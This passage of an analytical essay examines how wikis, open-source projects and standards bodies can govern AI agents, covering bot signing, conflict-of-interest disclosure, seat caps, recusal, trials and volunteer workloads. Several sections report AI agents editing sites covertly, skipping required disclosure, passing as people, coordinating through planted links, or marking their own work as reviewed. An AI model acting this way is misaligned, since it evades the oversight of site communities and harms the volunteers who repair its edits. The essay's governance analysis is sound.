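Cloudflare had taken a similar shortcut a year earlier, though its commercial interest was different. It sells tools for blocking crawlers and has been testing a way to charge crawlers for access. Its Content Signals, announced in September 2025, let a site state separate preferences for search, AI training and the use of pages as input to a model. Keller describes how a licensing scheme led mainly by American publishers first based its terms on the IETF's draft, then replaced them with Cloudflare's. While the IETF looked for consensus, companies with large networks could deploy their own vocabulary and let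 others copy it.

### Proving who sent a bot

A preference about training doesn't stop an agent from editing pages. To stop one, a wiki usually needs to know who sent it, and another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way to prove that. Under IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), the operator publishes a public key at a standard web address and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs its requests with the private key and adds a header with the public key's location. The wiki can then check that the signature came from the holder of the private key.

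If the agents that the Wikimedia Foundation investigated had signed their requests, the Foundation might have identified their operator in minutes instead of months. But those agents also skipped the disclosure that Wikipedia requires, and an operator who skips disclosure may also skip signing, which leaves the traffic as anonymous as before. Even with signed requests, if a company signs for all the agents its customers run, the wiki can identify the company but not the customer who started the agent.

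Signing would become compulsory in practice if most sites refused unsigned requests. Noble (2026) warns about this in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. She supports protecting sites from bots that overload them, but argues that sites that admit only approved bots can charge for approval and shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups that cannot pay. The EFF also opposes some of the preference signals, partly because they could become legally binding in some countries.

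A volunteer site under heavy load may reasonably prioritize keeping its pages available to people over welcoming every new crawler. Site owners can already block entire ranges of internet addresses, but this also shuts out innocent visitors, and signatures could make the blocks more precise. If a hobbyist can publish a key on a free web page and sites accept it, the system would exclude few honest operators. If sites accept only keys that a handful of large companies vouch for, the EFF's fear would nearly come true.

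The group's founders considered this risk. An undated *DRAFT Charter* ruled out any new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The charter the IETF approved requires the group to consider the added burden on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". This wording is somewhat softer, although the drafters may have meant the same thing.

The people drafting the standard include employees of large companies. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare wrote early versions, and a June draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Major, 2026), has an author from Google. Google runs some of the web's biggest crawlers and Cloudflare helps sites block crawlers, so their interests differ on some points. But both can manage keys easily, which would be harder for a volunteer with one link-repair bot. The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April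 2026. In September it was still working on a draft, and IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page listed it as active.

### Do companies slow standards down or tilt them?

Both IETF groups are late, and Timothy Simcoe's 2012 paper *Standard Setting Committees* suggests a reason. He studied the IETF from 1993 to 2003, when the internet was changing from a research network into a business and its standards were taking longer to finish. He estimated how commercial each working group was from the email addresses of the people in its discussions.

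Difficult subjects may take longer and also attract more companies, so a simple comparison could mislead. Simcoe therefore compared proposed standards with documents that the IETF publishes without making them standards. The same groups produce both, but companies have less reason to fight over a document that nobody is expected to follow. Commercial participation was associated with longer delays for the standards in particular, and he concluded that conflict over who would gain from them had contributed to the slowdown.

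Simcoe's data end more than 20 years ago and measure speed, not quality. The delay at AI Preferences fits his account, but the publishers there also have money at stake, and some of the objections came from public-interest groups that don't. Delay helps companies that want to collect sites' pages, because they can keep doing so until sites have an agreed way to refuse AI uses.

The EU's AI Act leaves many technical details to standards, and a company that follows the official ones is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. *Bias baked in*, published by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025, classed 55% of the committee's 143 members as representing companies or consultancies and 9%, or about 13 people, as representing civil society.

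This is a rough measure of influence. National standards bodies vote on the finished text, so a majority of the experts isn't a majority of the votes. A consultant may have clients on either side or none, and a firm that uses AI to screen job applicants may want different rules from the company that sold it the model. Still, national bodies depend on experts like these for advice, and 13 people will struggle to follow a large programme of technical work. The count is good evidence that companies had more chances to shape the text, but not that they weakened it.

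### Standards that nobody adopts

Companies can answer that a standard will go unused if the people who must implement it don't help write it. Do Not Track, a browser setting for asking sites not to track the user, is a well-known failure. The World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, began work on it in 2011. Browsers added the setting, but few sites honoured it, and the consortium closed the working group in 2019. Keller reports that ai.txt, a smaller effort to create another file for refusing AI training, ended after the company behind it apparently stopped operating in summer 2025.

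MCP, by contrast, spread to Anthropic's competitors. It began as an internal project by engineers who understood the problem, and within a year of its release, products from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft supported it.

However, MCP also offered those competitors something they wanted. Honouring Do Not Track meant giving up valuable data, so advertising companies had little reason to do it, even though some had helped with the work. A standard that lets sites turn agents away is more like Do Not Track. Having agent makers on the committee may produce a signal their software can read, but they may still ignore it unless a law, a customer or bad publicity gives them a reason to honour it.

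Implementers can have influence without a vote. If Google will not support a signal, it can explain why on a mailing list, and the other participants will have to take the refusal seriously. Sites have some similar power, because MCP is less useful if nobody offers data through it. But thousands of volunteer communities would find it very hard to organise a joint refusal, whereas four companies announced their support for Kelley's signal in the same week.

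## Safeguards for rule-making with interested participants

Volunteers on a small wiki control how their site makes its rules, even if they can't do much about a signal that four AI companies have agreed on. They can ask operators to declare their stake, keep operators out of the final decision, limit how many seats one employer holds, and test operators' claims. Older communities have used most of these safeguards against other conflicts of interest, and several have put exact numbers in their rules.

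### Declaring agents and employers

Under Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, as it stood in April 2024, paid editors must disclose who is paying them, on whose behalf they edit, and any other relevant affiliation. They should do so on their user page, on the discussion pages of affected articles, and wherever they discuss the topic. People who change the guideline itself, or discuss changing it, must also disclose whether anyone has paid them to edit Wikipedia.

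A community could copy this disclosure practice for its rules on agents. Starting with their first comment on such a rule, participants would state which agents they run on the site, under which accounts, and whether they or their employer sell agents. They would add the notice themselves, though Wikipedia also lets other editors add it for someone who has left it out.

A disclosure rule makes it harder to argue for an employer's interest while posing as an ordinary member, or to have five agents agree under five names. A dishonest operator can still fail to disclose, but if the community finds out later, it can act on the broken rule without proving intent, which is usually the hardest part of alleging capture.

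Privacy limits how much a community can ask participants to disclose, because an employer's name may be enough to identify a person. A small wiki could accept "I work for a company that sells coding agents", which tells the volunteers that the commenter probably wants looser rules. But without the company's name, they won't notice if four commenters are colleagues.

### Does disclosure lead to better advice?

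Volunteers who know about an operator's stake still have to decide how far to discount what he says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how well people do this. They asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar, and paid them more for accurate estimates. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, and received advice from participants who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. When advisers were paid more for high estimates, the researchers told some estimators and not others.

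Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when the estimators knew. The estimators who knew discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to cancel the extra $4, and they earned less than those who didn't know.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice, much as the operator does in the Crawford–Sobel model. They may also feel that exaggerating is fair once they have warned the listener. Exaggeration does no extra harm in the model because the listener knows exactly how much to subtract. Real listeners don't know how much to subtract, and they find it hard to ignore a number they have heard, even if they know it is worthless. Cain's dissertation, also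 called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. Their guesses leaned towards the number they had just calculated.

Later experiments suggest that disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled in. Each then advised someone who could see only nine of the dots and would earn $5 for an estimate within 10 of the right number. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. In the second, with 101 pairs, advisers could instead choose to earn $5 for an accurate estimate.

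| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict unavoidable:** average exaggeration in the advice | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Accurate estimates | 28% | 13% |
| **Conflict avoidable:** advisers who accepted it | 63% | 33% |
| Average exaggeration in the advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Accurate estimates | 14% | 35% |

The first experiment had much the same result as the coin-jar experiment, although the difference in accurate estimates could be due to chance. People trusted the advice less after disclosure but still followed it too closely. In the second experiment, disclosure helped mainly because more advisers turned down the conflict of interest. Most of them gave ethical reasons, and on average those who turned it down earned less than those who accepted it.

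A third experiment, with 248 advisers, also let some of them choose whether to disclose. 39% of advisers chose the conflict when there was no disclosure, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. The difference between compulsory and voluntary disclosure could have been due to chance. However, the researchers told the people receiving advice whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. On a busy wiki, nobody may notice a missing declaration, so voluntary disclosure would probably be less effective there.

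Many operators are more like the advisers in the first experiment. Someone who already runs an agent, or works for a company that sells them, can't easily drop the conflict of interest before commenting on a rule. But an administrator can turn down free use of a vendor's model, and a member of a bot approval group can decide not to run her own agent. A community should therefore adopt its disclosure rule before anyone takes on such a tie, when having to declare it can still deter them.

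Evidence from medicine on the effects of disclosure is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reviews studies of American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drug, including antidepressants and statins. The federal law hardly changed the average payment, but companies began paying more money to fewer doctors. In states with public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had been accepting less than $100 and rose for those accepting more. If people who run agents respond similarly, having to declare an interest might deter a hobbyist with a small stake but not a company's employee.

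Deck and Tracy also ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which clients could rate their advisers. The ratings curbed self-serving advice only when there was no disclosure, so two safeguards together don't always work better than one. In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people could trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they now knew the adviser would benefit.

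Other experiments have had better results, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. An operator arguing about edit limits usually believes most of what he says. But the estimators were advised by strangers and had nobody to consult, while volunteers can discuss an operator's claims for weeks and check some of them. The experiments are therefore good evidence that individuals discount biased advice badly, but weaker evidence about how well groups do it.

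*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A wiki can apply this by asking someone without a stake for a figure and publishing it next to the operator's. The volunteers could also write down their own figures before they read the operator's.

### Limits on seats

Caps on seats limit an interested group's control over decisions, but not its ability to persuade other members. *PEP 13* (2018), which sets out how the Python programming language is governed, allows at most two of the five steering council members to work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates in an election share an employer, the lowest-ranked of the three loses the seat to the candidate in sixth place. If a member changes jobs and breaks the limit, someone has to resign.

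The stated reason for the cap is that "the mere appearance" of one company dominating Python could erode trust. In *Flaw in PEP 8015 vote for Steering Committee*, a supporter of the cap asked people to imagine the headlines if Microsoft's purchase of GitHub had also given it a majority on Python's council. He stressed that asking a member to step down was not a judgment on that person.

The Kubernetes project, which develops a widely used system for running software across many computers, allows any one company at most a third of the seats on its steering committee. The committee has seven seats, so the limit is two. In April 2026, two members came from Google, according to Kubernetes' *Steering Committee*. The IETF has a similar rule for its nominating committee, which picks candidates for its leadership posts. That committee's ten voting members are chosen by lottery from volunteers, and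 no more than two may have the same primary affiliation.

| Body | Seats | Most from one employer | If a job change breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python steering council | 5 | 2 | One or more members must resign |
| Kubernetes steering committee | 7 | 2 | Members must resign; if too few do, the company loses all its seats |
| IETF nominating committee | 10 voting | 2 | Everyone may stay |

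The IETF can probably be lenient because each committee serves only about 15 months. Kubernetes members serve for two years, and a company could otherwise gain a majority by hiring people who already had seats.

In *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, Duke (2023), who lists Google as his employer, calculated how hard it would be to capture the IETF's nominating committee. If there are 300 ordinary volunteers and no cap, a company needs 365 volunteers of its own for an even chance of winning six of the ten seats. With the cap, no company can win more than two seats, so at least three would have to work together. The IETF draws names one at a time and skips anyone whose employer already has two seats. Under this procedure, the companies would need about 570 volunteers between them, so Duke's estimate of 771 looks too high. Either way, hundreds of unfamiliar people would have to volunteer at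 once, and Duke expects others to notice.

He also describes two ways around the cap. Volunteers can lie about their employer, which the IETF doesn't routinely check, although it publishes the list so that others can. One person can also register for online meetings under several names and qualify each name by logging in to a session at each of three meetings. AI agents could make this much easier, so a small community that relies on a cap needs a way to know that its members are different people.

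In April 2026, members of PeeringDB, a database that networks use to arrange connections with each other, argued about whether they needed to limit the number of directors from one organisation. Two employees of DE-CIX, which runs internet exchanges, were standing for the five-member board. The mailing-list thread *Risk of excessive DE-CIX influence on PeeringDB*, which includes Wodarek (2026), begins with a request that one of them withdraw before nominations closed in about eight hours. John van Oppen objected that two seats out of five were no real risk and that voters could deal with appearances themselves. Barry O'Donovan would happily have voted for either candidate but wanted a limit of one director per organisation. He pointed out that the bylaws already prevented affiliated members from having more than one vote.

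Both candidates stayed in the race and lost. *Results of 2026 Election* (Bong, 2026) lists ten candidates for two seats and reports that 137 of the 169 registered organisations voted. The result gives van Oppen's argument some support, though the voters may simply have preferred other people. Asking a named candidate to withdraw on the last day is also an unpleasant way to settle the matter, and a rule adopted in a year without such a dispute would have spared both candidates.

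Seattle IX, an internet exchange, adopted a stricter rule the following month. Its *Consent of Directors in Lieu of Annual Meeting* (2026) bars anyone affiliated with a director who is staying on from standing for election. People count as affiliated if one controls the other, if they share an affiliated company, or if they live in the same household, and the secretary decides unclear cases. A cap needs a definition like this because two subsidiaries of one company could otherwise be treated as separate employers.

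Even a strict cap on members from the same employer doesn't limit how many come from the same industry. Python's council could have five members from five companies that sell coding agents and still obey its rule. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits American standards developers, addresses this by considering participants' interests as well as their employers. Its Essential Requirements sort participants into categories such as producers, users and people with a general interest. By ANSI's traditional criteria for balance, no category should make up more than a third of a group working on a safety standard, or a majority of a group working on any other standard.

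ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the 2025 edition of these requirements remained in effect unchanged. The requirements also forbid any individual, organisation or category to dominate the process, but ANSI requires a test for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing. A developer whose group lacks balance must try to recruit more people. The requirements are therefore less rigid than they look from the numbers alone. *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) finds no generally accepted definition of balance among standards bodies.

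A wiki could adapt the idea by treating everyone who runs or sells agents as one category. On a panel of five, ANSI's majority criterion would allow that category two seats, regardless of employer, and the stricter criterion for safety standards would allow one. Most of the panel would then be people who clean up after agents or simply use the site. This would also help counter an outlook shared by people who run or sell agents for different employers, which a cap on seats per employer would not do.

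### Who has to step aside?

Recusal applies to a single decision. On Python's council, a member with a conflict of interest on a vote must abstain, and a proposal passes if it wins more than half of the remaining votes. In its 2024 version, the Kubernetes committee's charter lets members abstain for any reason but doesn't require them to abstain because of a conflict. A proposal there normally needs four votes, however many members abstain.

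The method of counting votes matters when many members have a stake. If four of Python's five members had to abstain, the fifth would decide alone. If four of the seven Kubernetes members abstained, nothing could pass and the existing rule would stay. That may suit a wiki that bars agents until it has agreed on a rule, but it would work badly for a project where agents can already do as they like and volunteers are trying to stop them.

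A community also has to define a conflict of interest, which PEP 13 does not do. Many maintainers now use AI tools to write code, and excluding all of them would leave some projects with nobody to vote. It makes more sense to exclude people who sell agents, work for a company that does, or run an agent that the rule would cover. Someone who only uses a coding assistant also has a stake, but it is closer to a volunteer's interest in having less work. Members should first apply this test to themselves. If others disagree with a member's answer, the remaining members can decide, as they do in Kubernetes when it is unclear whether two members work for the same company.

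Strict recusal can remove the people who understand agents best. Suppose a project's five maintainers, three of whom run coding agents, are considering a rule that an agent may submit code only after a person has reviewed it. If the three leave the discussion, the other two may not know that an agent can mark its own work as reviewed, or that software can block submissions until a person approves them. They might adopt a rule that looks strict but does little, or ban something harmless because nobody was there to explain it.

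### Letting operators draft but not decide

The three maintainers could instead give evidence and write a draft, and leave the decision to the other two. The IETF's nominating committee works similarly. Besides its ten voting members, it has liaisons from the IETF's leadership bodies and may add advisers. The liaisons and advisers supply information and join discussions but do not vote on the candidates. The committee can learn what a job involves from people who know it well, without letting them choose their own colleagues.

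Keeping drafters out of the final decision would probably not have changed the AI rules of three open-source projects, the Linux kernel, LLVM and Gentoo. The main drafters in the Linux kernel and LLVM didn't make the final decision, and Gentoo's council would have passed Michał Górny's proposed ban without his vote.

The arrangement also failed to catch the clearest problem in those cases. Sasha Levin's draft left out two of the points that kernel maintainers had agreed on, and nobody objected. Keeping an interested drafter out of the decision prevents him from approving his own text, but it doesn't make anyone else notice what is missing.

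The people who ratify a draft therefore need to check it themselves. Wikipedia advises volunteers handling a paid editor's proposed text to make sure that it leaves out nothing important, and to look for independent sources instead of relying on the ones the paid editor offers. They should also credit the paid editor in the page history and link to the request. Before they see the operator's draft of a rule on agents, volunteers could list the questions the rule has to answer, and later check the draft against the list. The kernel maintainers' four points would have worked well as such a list.

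The person who closes the discussion should also have no stake in agents and should not have taken part in the argument. On an end date announced at the start, the closer would write down the main objections and how the group answered each one. The fixed date prevents an operator from winning just by continuing to post after everyone else has given up, and in a written summary, 60 near-identical comments count as one argument. This doesn't help if the closer lacks the facts or already sees agents the way their makers do.

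In the Crawford–Sobel example, a community does worse by taking advice from an operator with a small bias than by letting him set the limit himself. But real volunteers seldom know how biased an operator is, and they can often check what he says against his records. Taking operators' advice without letting them decide therefore seems worth this drawback when they have to support their evidence with logs, and much less useful when volunteers have only the operators' word.

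This safeguard also requires at least one capable person without a stake to close the discussion. If a project's only maintainer sells agents, nobody inside the project can do it, and a maintainer from a neighbouring project might have to. Without knowing much about the code, the outsider could still judge whether the project's maintainer had answered the objections.

### Trials with published logs

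A trial is useful when the community can't settle a disagreement by argument. For example, an operator might say that his agent's edits no longer need checking, and volunteers might disagree. Wikipedia uses short trials to approve individual bots, and a community can use the same method to choose between two rules.

For two months, the wiki could send a random half of the agent's edits to a volunteer before publication and publish the rest immediately. Someone with no stake in the result would then check a sample from both halves and compare the mistakes that reached readers with the time volunteers spent on review. The operator would publish the agent's instructions, the model version and a log of each step, with passwords and private data removed. The volunteers, not the operator, would choose the dates and the sample.

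Both sides should agree beforehand on which results would lead to which rule. Otherwise, the operator can later call a 3% error rate low, while opponents call it high. The sample also has to be large enough. To show that the true error rate is probably below 1%, a checker would need to check about 300 edits and find no mistakes.

Such a trial makes it much harder for operators to publish only their best results. The results can still go out of date if the agent later changes. Careful operators may also volunteer while careless ones stay away, which would make the results a poor guide to what would happen if everyone followed the looser rule.

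### Rules that expire

Early rules tend to last, and a rule written for this year's agents may soon be out of date. An expiry date forces people to decide again whether to keep the rule. The IETF used one when the pandemic moved its meetings online and nobody could meet the in-person attendance requirement for joining its nominating committee. *Additional Criteria for Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Brian Carpenter and Stephen Farrell, 2021) set out new criteria as an experiment for one committee cycle, or at most two.

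Rich Salz, who had chaired the 2022–23 committee, reported the results in *Second Report on the RFC 8989 Experiment* (2023). A month later the IETF made the criteria permanent in Duke's document, which also analysed the risk of capture. The criteria stayed the same, but the expiry date gave people a reason to examine them before keeping them.

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot loses its approval, after a week's notice, if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years. A bot that keeps running can use the same approval indefinitely. This is reasonable for a script that does the same thing every day, but an agent's approval should probably also lapse when its operator switches to a different model, because the earlier trial tested the old one.

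If a ban expires and agents may then do as they like, the volunteers have to organise to renew it, whereas the operators have to organise if a permission expires. Operators usually have more at stake per person and can pay someone to track the date, so it is safer for the stricter rule to take effect on expiry. But a community that considers its ban a mistake may reasonably want the opposite.

Frequent reviews also help people who keep proposing the same change. If a proposal to loosen a rule has a 10% chance of passing each time, five annual reviews give it a 41% chance of passing at least once. A review every two years, or after a major change in the agents, would reduce this risk. A community can also make its safeguards harder to change than its ordinary rules. Python's core team can amend PEP 13, including its cap on council members from the same employer, only with two-thirds of the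 votes cast in a two-week vote.

None of these safeguards stops an operator from gaining influence by paying for a project's servers. Disclosure would reveal the payment and recusal would keep the operator out of the decision, but the maintainers would still know who funds the servers and could favor that operator because of it.

| Safeguard | When it applies | Influence it blocks | Influence it leaves open |
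|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of agents and employer | At a person's first comment on the rule | Posing as a disinterested member | Exaggerated advice |
| Recusal | When a vote covers agents the person runs or sells | Deciding in one's own favour | Persuading those who still vote |
| Affiliation cap | At elections and after job changes | One company holding a majority | Several companies wanting the same thing |
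| Separate drafting and ratifying | When an operator writes a draft | Approving one's own text | Leaving points out of the draft |
| Uninvolved closure | On an end date announced in advance | Outlasting opponents or flooding the discussion | A closer who shares the operators' outlook |
| Trial with published logs | When the two sides dispute a fact about an agent | Publishing only favourable results | Changes to the agent after the trial |
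| Expiry date | On a set date or after a change of model | An early rule surviving through neglect | Repeated attempts to loosen the rule |

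## What a small community can afford and enforce

Most of these safeguards come from bodies with hundreds of participants, and some of those bodies have paid staff. Six people who run a small wiki could copy every safeguard into their rules in an afternoon, but they might not have the time to carry them out.

### A budget for six volunteers

Suppose the six together have ten hours a week, or 520 hours a year, left after ordinary upkeep. The table gives illustrative guesses of how many hours each safeguard would take in its first year.

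| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss and adopt a rule | Six people, three hours each | 18 |
| Check declarations of agents and employers | Two hours to write the notice, then ten minutes a week | 11 |
| Apply recusal and an affiliation cap | A few short discussions | 3 |
| Check an operator's draft | Four people, two hours each | 8 |
| Find and brief an outside closer | One discussion | 4 |
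| Review the rule when it expires | Six people, one hour each | 6 |
| Approve agents after a 50-edit trial | One request a month, eight hours each | 96 |
| Compare two rules in a two-month trial | 600 reviews at three minutes, 600 checks at five, ten hours of preparation | 90 |
| Check every edit by one approved agent | 20 edits a day, three minutes each | 365 |

The first six tasks take 50 hours, about a tenth of the hours the volunteers have in a year. The approvals and the comparison of two rules bring the total to 236 hours. That leaves about five and a half hours a week for repairing damage by agents nobody approved. But the comparison takes 90 hours within two months, and the group has only about 86 in that time, so the volunteers would have to drop everything else. Checking every edit by a single agent would raise the total to 601 hours, more than the volunteers have in a year.

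Ten spare hours may be a generous estimate. *The more maintainers get paid, the more they work on open source* (Grams, 2023) reports a survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers. Of the unpaid maintainers, 23% of those who wanted pay and 6% of those who didn't spent more than ten hours a week on maintenance of any kind. Six people is also a larger team than the average in IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026), a survey by a nonprofit that supports moderators on Mastodon and similar networks. It counted 290 moderators across 184 services, or about 1.6 per service.

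The work may also fall mostly on one person. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022) found that the busiest tenth of a sample of Reddit moderators did 68% of the work by time, while the median moderator spent ten seconds a day. Those figures pool many communities, so they are only a hint about how six people would share the work. But if one of the six supplies most of the ten hours, the community loses most of that time if she leaves, and one in five of the moderators IFTAS surveyed reported trauma or burnout.

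The table probably leaves out some work. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, found that counting only moderators' publicly visible actions drastically underestimates their work. A sudden rise in volume would also upset the time budget. In a LeadDev article, Marty Haught of Ruby Central estimated that 20 to 50 security reports in a week could take a full day to review, whereas the job once took perhaps 15 minutes. One such week would take most of the six volunteers' time.

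### Limits on enforcement

Even with enough hours, the six could not reliably find out who runs an agent. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. Agents that seemed to be OpenAI's made close to 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help each other with tasks. That is about one edit every three days, which could easily pass for a student's activity. Independent researchers, not the operator, revealed the edits. Small sites can't count on such help, and some have nobody left to enforce a rule. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes DSEwiki, the German wiki that agents flooded with posts, as abandoned.

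Agents can also pass as people. One editor quoted by The Wikipedian was willing to bet that anyone in Wikipedia's debate on agents could build one that edited undetected. Automated checks don't solve this. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, a discussion about the website of the volunteer-made world map OpenStreetMap, Norman (2026) reported that most AI-written submissions passed the project's automated tests.

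Trying harder to catch agents leads to false accusations. Suppose a wiki gets 200 edits a week from people and ten from agents, and a detector classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will flag about ten edits by people and nine or ten by agents, so roughly half the accusations will be wrong. If every accusation takes half an hour to settle, together they will use up the volunteers' ten hours. False accusations can also drive good people away. In the forum thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years' standing describes a false accusation over an article they had mostly written, and calls the attempt to get it corrected "bruising". This is one side of a dispute, but losing many people this way would seriously harm a community with only six volunteers.

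A group of six may have no one suitable to close a discussion. If two members run agents, one drafted the rule and two argued about it, only one is left. Many groups are even smaller. FOSSlife's *Most Open Source Software Maintainers Are Unpaid* reports that 44% of maintainers in a Tidelift survey maintained their project alone. Small projects may also be the most likely to have a decider with a stake in the outcome, since Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes teams that run dozens of agent submissions past a single reviewer.

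The site's host may also control the tools. *Bots*, a page on the video game fan site Stellar Dawn Wiki, says that only the host's staff can flag an account as a bot, though they look for the community's consensus first. This dependence is mild because the flag only hides edits from a list. Dependence on the host matters more on GitHub, which has not given maintainers a simple way to refuse agents while admitting new people. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) instead recommends that projects use AI to sort incoming issues and spot duplicates. This could save the six volunteers several hours a week, but they would rely on an AI company to protect them from AI agents. IFTAS expects moderators to face a similar risk, which it calls "commercial capture", if a few corporate services become the only practical way to handle heavy traffic.

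### The penalty on honest disclosure

Suppose a wiki blocks every agent it knows about and catches 30% of the hidden ones. An operator is certain to lose an agent he discloses but has a 70% chance of keeping one he hides. The rule therefore punishes operators for being honest, and over time the only agents still running will be hidden ones.

Wikipedia's experience illustrates the problem but doesn't prove it. Editors blocked TomWikiAssist, which admitted to being an AI when asked, but they also blocked HermeneuticMind, which never explained itself. Nobody can count the agents they missed. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) notes that software developers may emphasise, hide or blur their use of AI depending on what they think is welcome in a project.

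An approval route with a small trial gives operators a reason to declare their agents. In the example, if the worst penalty for hiding an agent is a block, declaring it is the better choice only when the chance of approval is above 70%. Suppose an operator caught hiding an agent also loses his own account, which he values as much as the agent. He then has a 70% chance of keeping the hidden agent and a 30% chance of losing the account, so hiding is worth 40% of the agent's value to him. Declaring becomes the better choice when the chance of approval is above 40%, if applying takes little time.

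A community can encourage disclosure by punishing concealment more heavily than the use of AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, studied 281 AI policies, mostly from popular open-source projects, and found that 48.8% required disclosure. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, tells contributors that it won't penalize them for using AI but will reject submissions it suspects of undisclosed use. Mypy, a tool for checking Python code, closes submissions from newcomers that are mostly AI-written with little human input, which gives newcomers a reason to disclose less.

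Deno's approach still depends on suspicion, which can fall on innocent people. Vitest, a testing tool, has a method that takes less work. Its maintainers label a submission "maybe automated" if they think no human was involved, and close it after three days unless a real person responds. They don't have to prove who wrote the code. An agent could write the response too, but an honest newcomer can clear up a mistaken label in a minute.

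The approval route has to fit the time volunteers have, though. They can manage one eight-hour review a month, but if three operators apply every month, 12 requests will be waiting after six months. The next applicant then faces a wait of about a year, and many operators would rather run their agents without approval. The volunteers can shorten the queue by spending ten minutes on a first reading and declining anything vague. That helps the operator of a link-repair agent, but not someone whose agent picks its own tasks, who has almost no chance of approval and so still has a reason to hide the agent.

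### Refusing agents unless approved

The rule that requires the least work from volunteers is to refuse every agent that has no approval. They can block an agent without showing that it did harm, and the operator has to make the case for approving it.

Libera.Chat, a chat network that many free-software projects use, has such a rule. Its staff assume that a language model may take any action its software allows, and bots may not join a channel without permission from the people who run that channel. According to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), agents kept arriving. Several operators had sent emails suggesting they thought the policy didn't cover their software. Libera.Chat prepared a clearer explanation for its FAQ, which should help with operators who misunderstood the policy but not with those who don't care about it.

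Some projects address agents directly. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tell any fully autonomous agent reading their guidelines to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. An instruction like this takes a few minutes to write, but Yang, He and Zhou (2026) point out in *To Ban or not to Ban?* that it works only if agents read and follow it, and that somebody has to keep it consistent with the rules for people.

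Refusing agents by default also turns away useful ones whose operators have no patience for paperwork, while a company can pay someone to apply. That may be acceptable if the volunteers have no time to examine agents, but they should then say plainly that they aren't taking applications, so that nobody wastes time applying.

### Making operators do the work or pay for it

A community can allow agents and make their operators responsible for checking the output. LLVM calls sending maintainers unreviewed AI output "extractive" because the maintainers then have to do the design and review work. Yang and colleagues give stricter examples. CloudNativePG, a database project, wants to shift the burden of proof back to the contributor, and Kornia, a computer-vision library, requires contributors to include their test logs with any functional change.

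If the operator checks all of his agent's edits and the six volunteers check a random 25 a month at five minutes each, the volunteers' checking time would drop from 365 hours a year to 25. Over the year they would check 300 edits, the number a trial would need to show an error rate below 1%.

An operator can claim to have checked edits he never read. An agent can write a convincing test log, and passing tests proves little. Maintainers of the security tool Metasploit complained of well-formatted AI submissions that did nothing they were supposed to do. Checking a sample of edits will eventually expose a careless operator, but somebody still has to repair the mistakes the sample missed, and the operator can disappear as soon as the repairs become tedious.

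Charging money is harder. The Wikimedia Foundation sells large commercial users a service that makes its data easier to reuse, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026). A six-person wiki has little to sell because operators can usually read its pages for free. It also could not make an anonymous operator pay for repairs.

If an operator did offer money, the wiki might come to depend on it. The services that reported their finances to IFTAS raised a combined $13,933 a month against fixed costs of $21,402. A company could easily cover the $7,469 shortfall. Khattar and Kostakis favour charging AI firms, but warn against opaque terms negotiated without real community oversight. They also suggest capping any one corporate client's share, though a cap would be little use to a wiki with only one company willing to pay.

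### Copying a larger project's rule

Borrowing a rule might cut the 18 hours of discussion to five or six. Communities can find rules to copy in the directory of links to organisations' AI policies kept by RedMonk (2026), a firm of software industry analysts, and in the collection published by Hora and colleagues. A developer who posts as hongminhee considered adopting something like the policy of Ghostty, a terminal program, for smaller projects. Ghostty's maintainers accept AI-assisted code only for issues they have already agreed to, and they want a person to have tested it fully.

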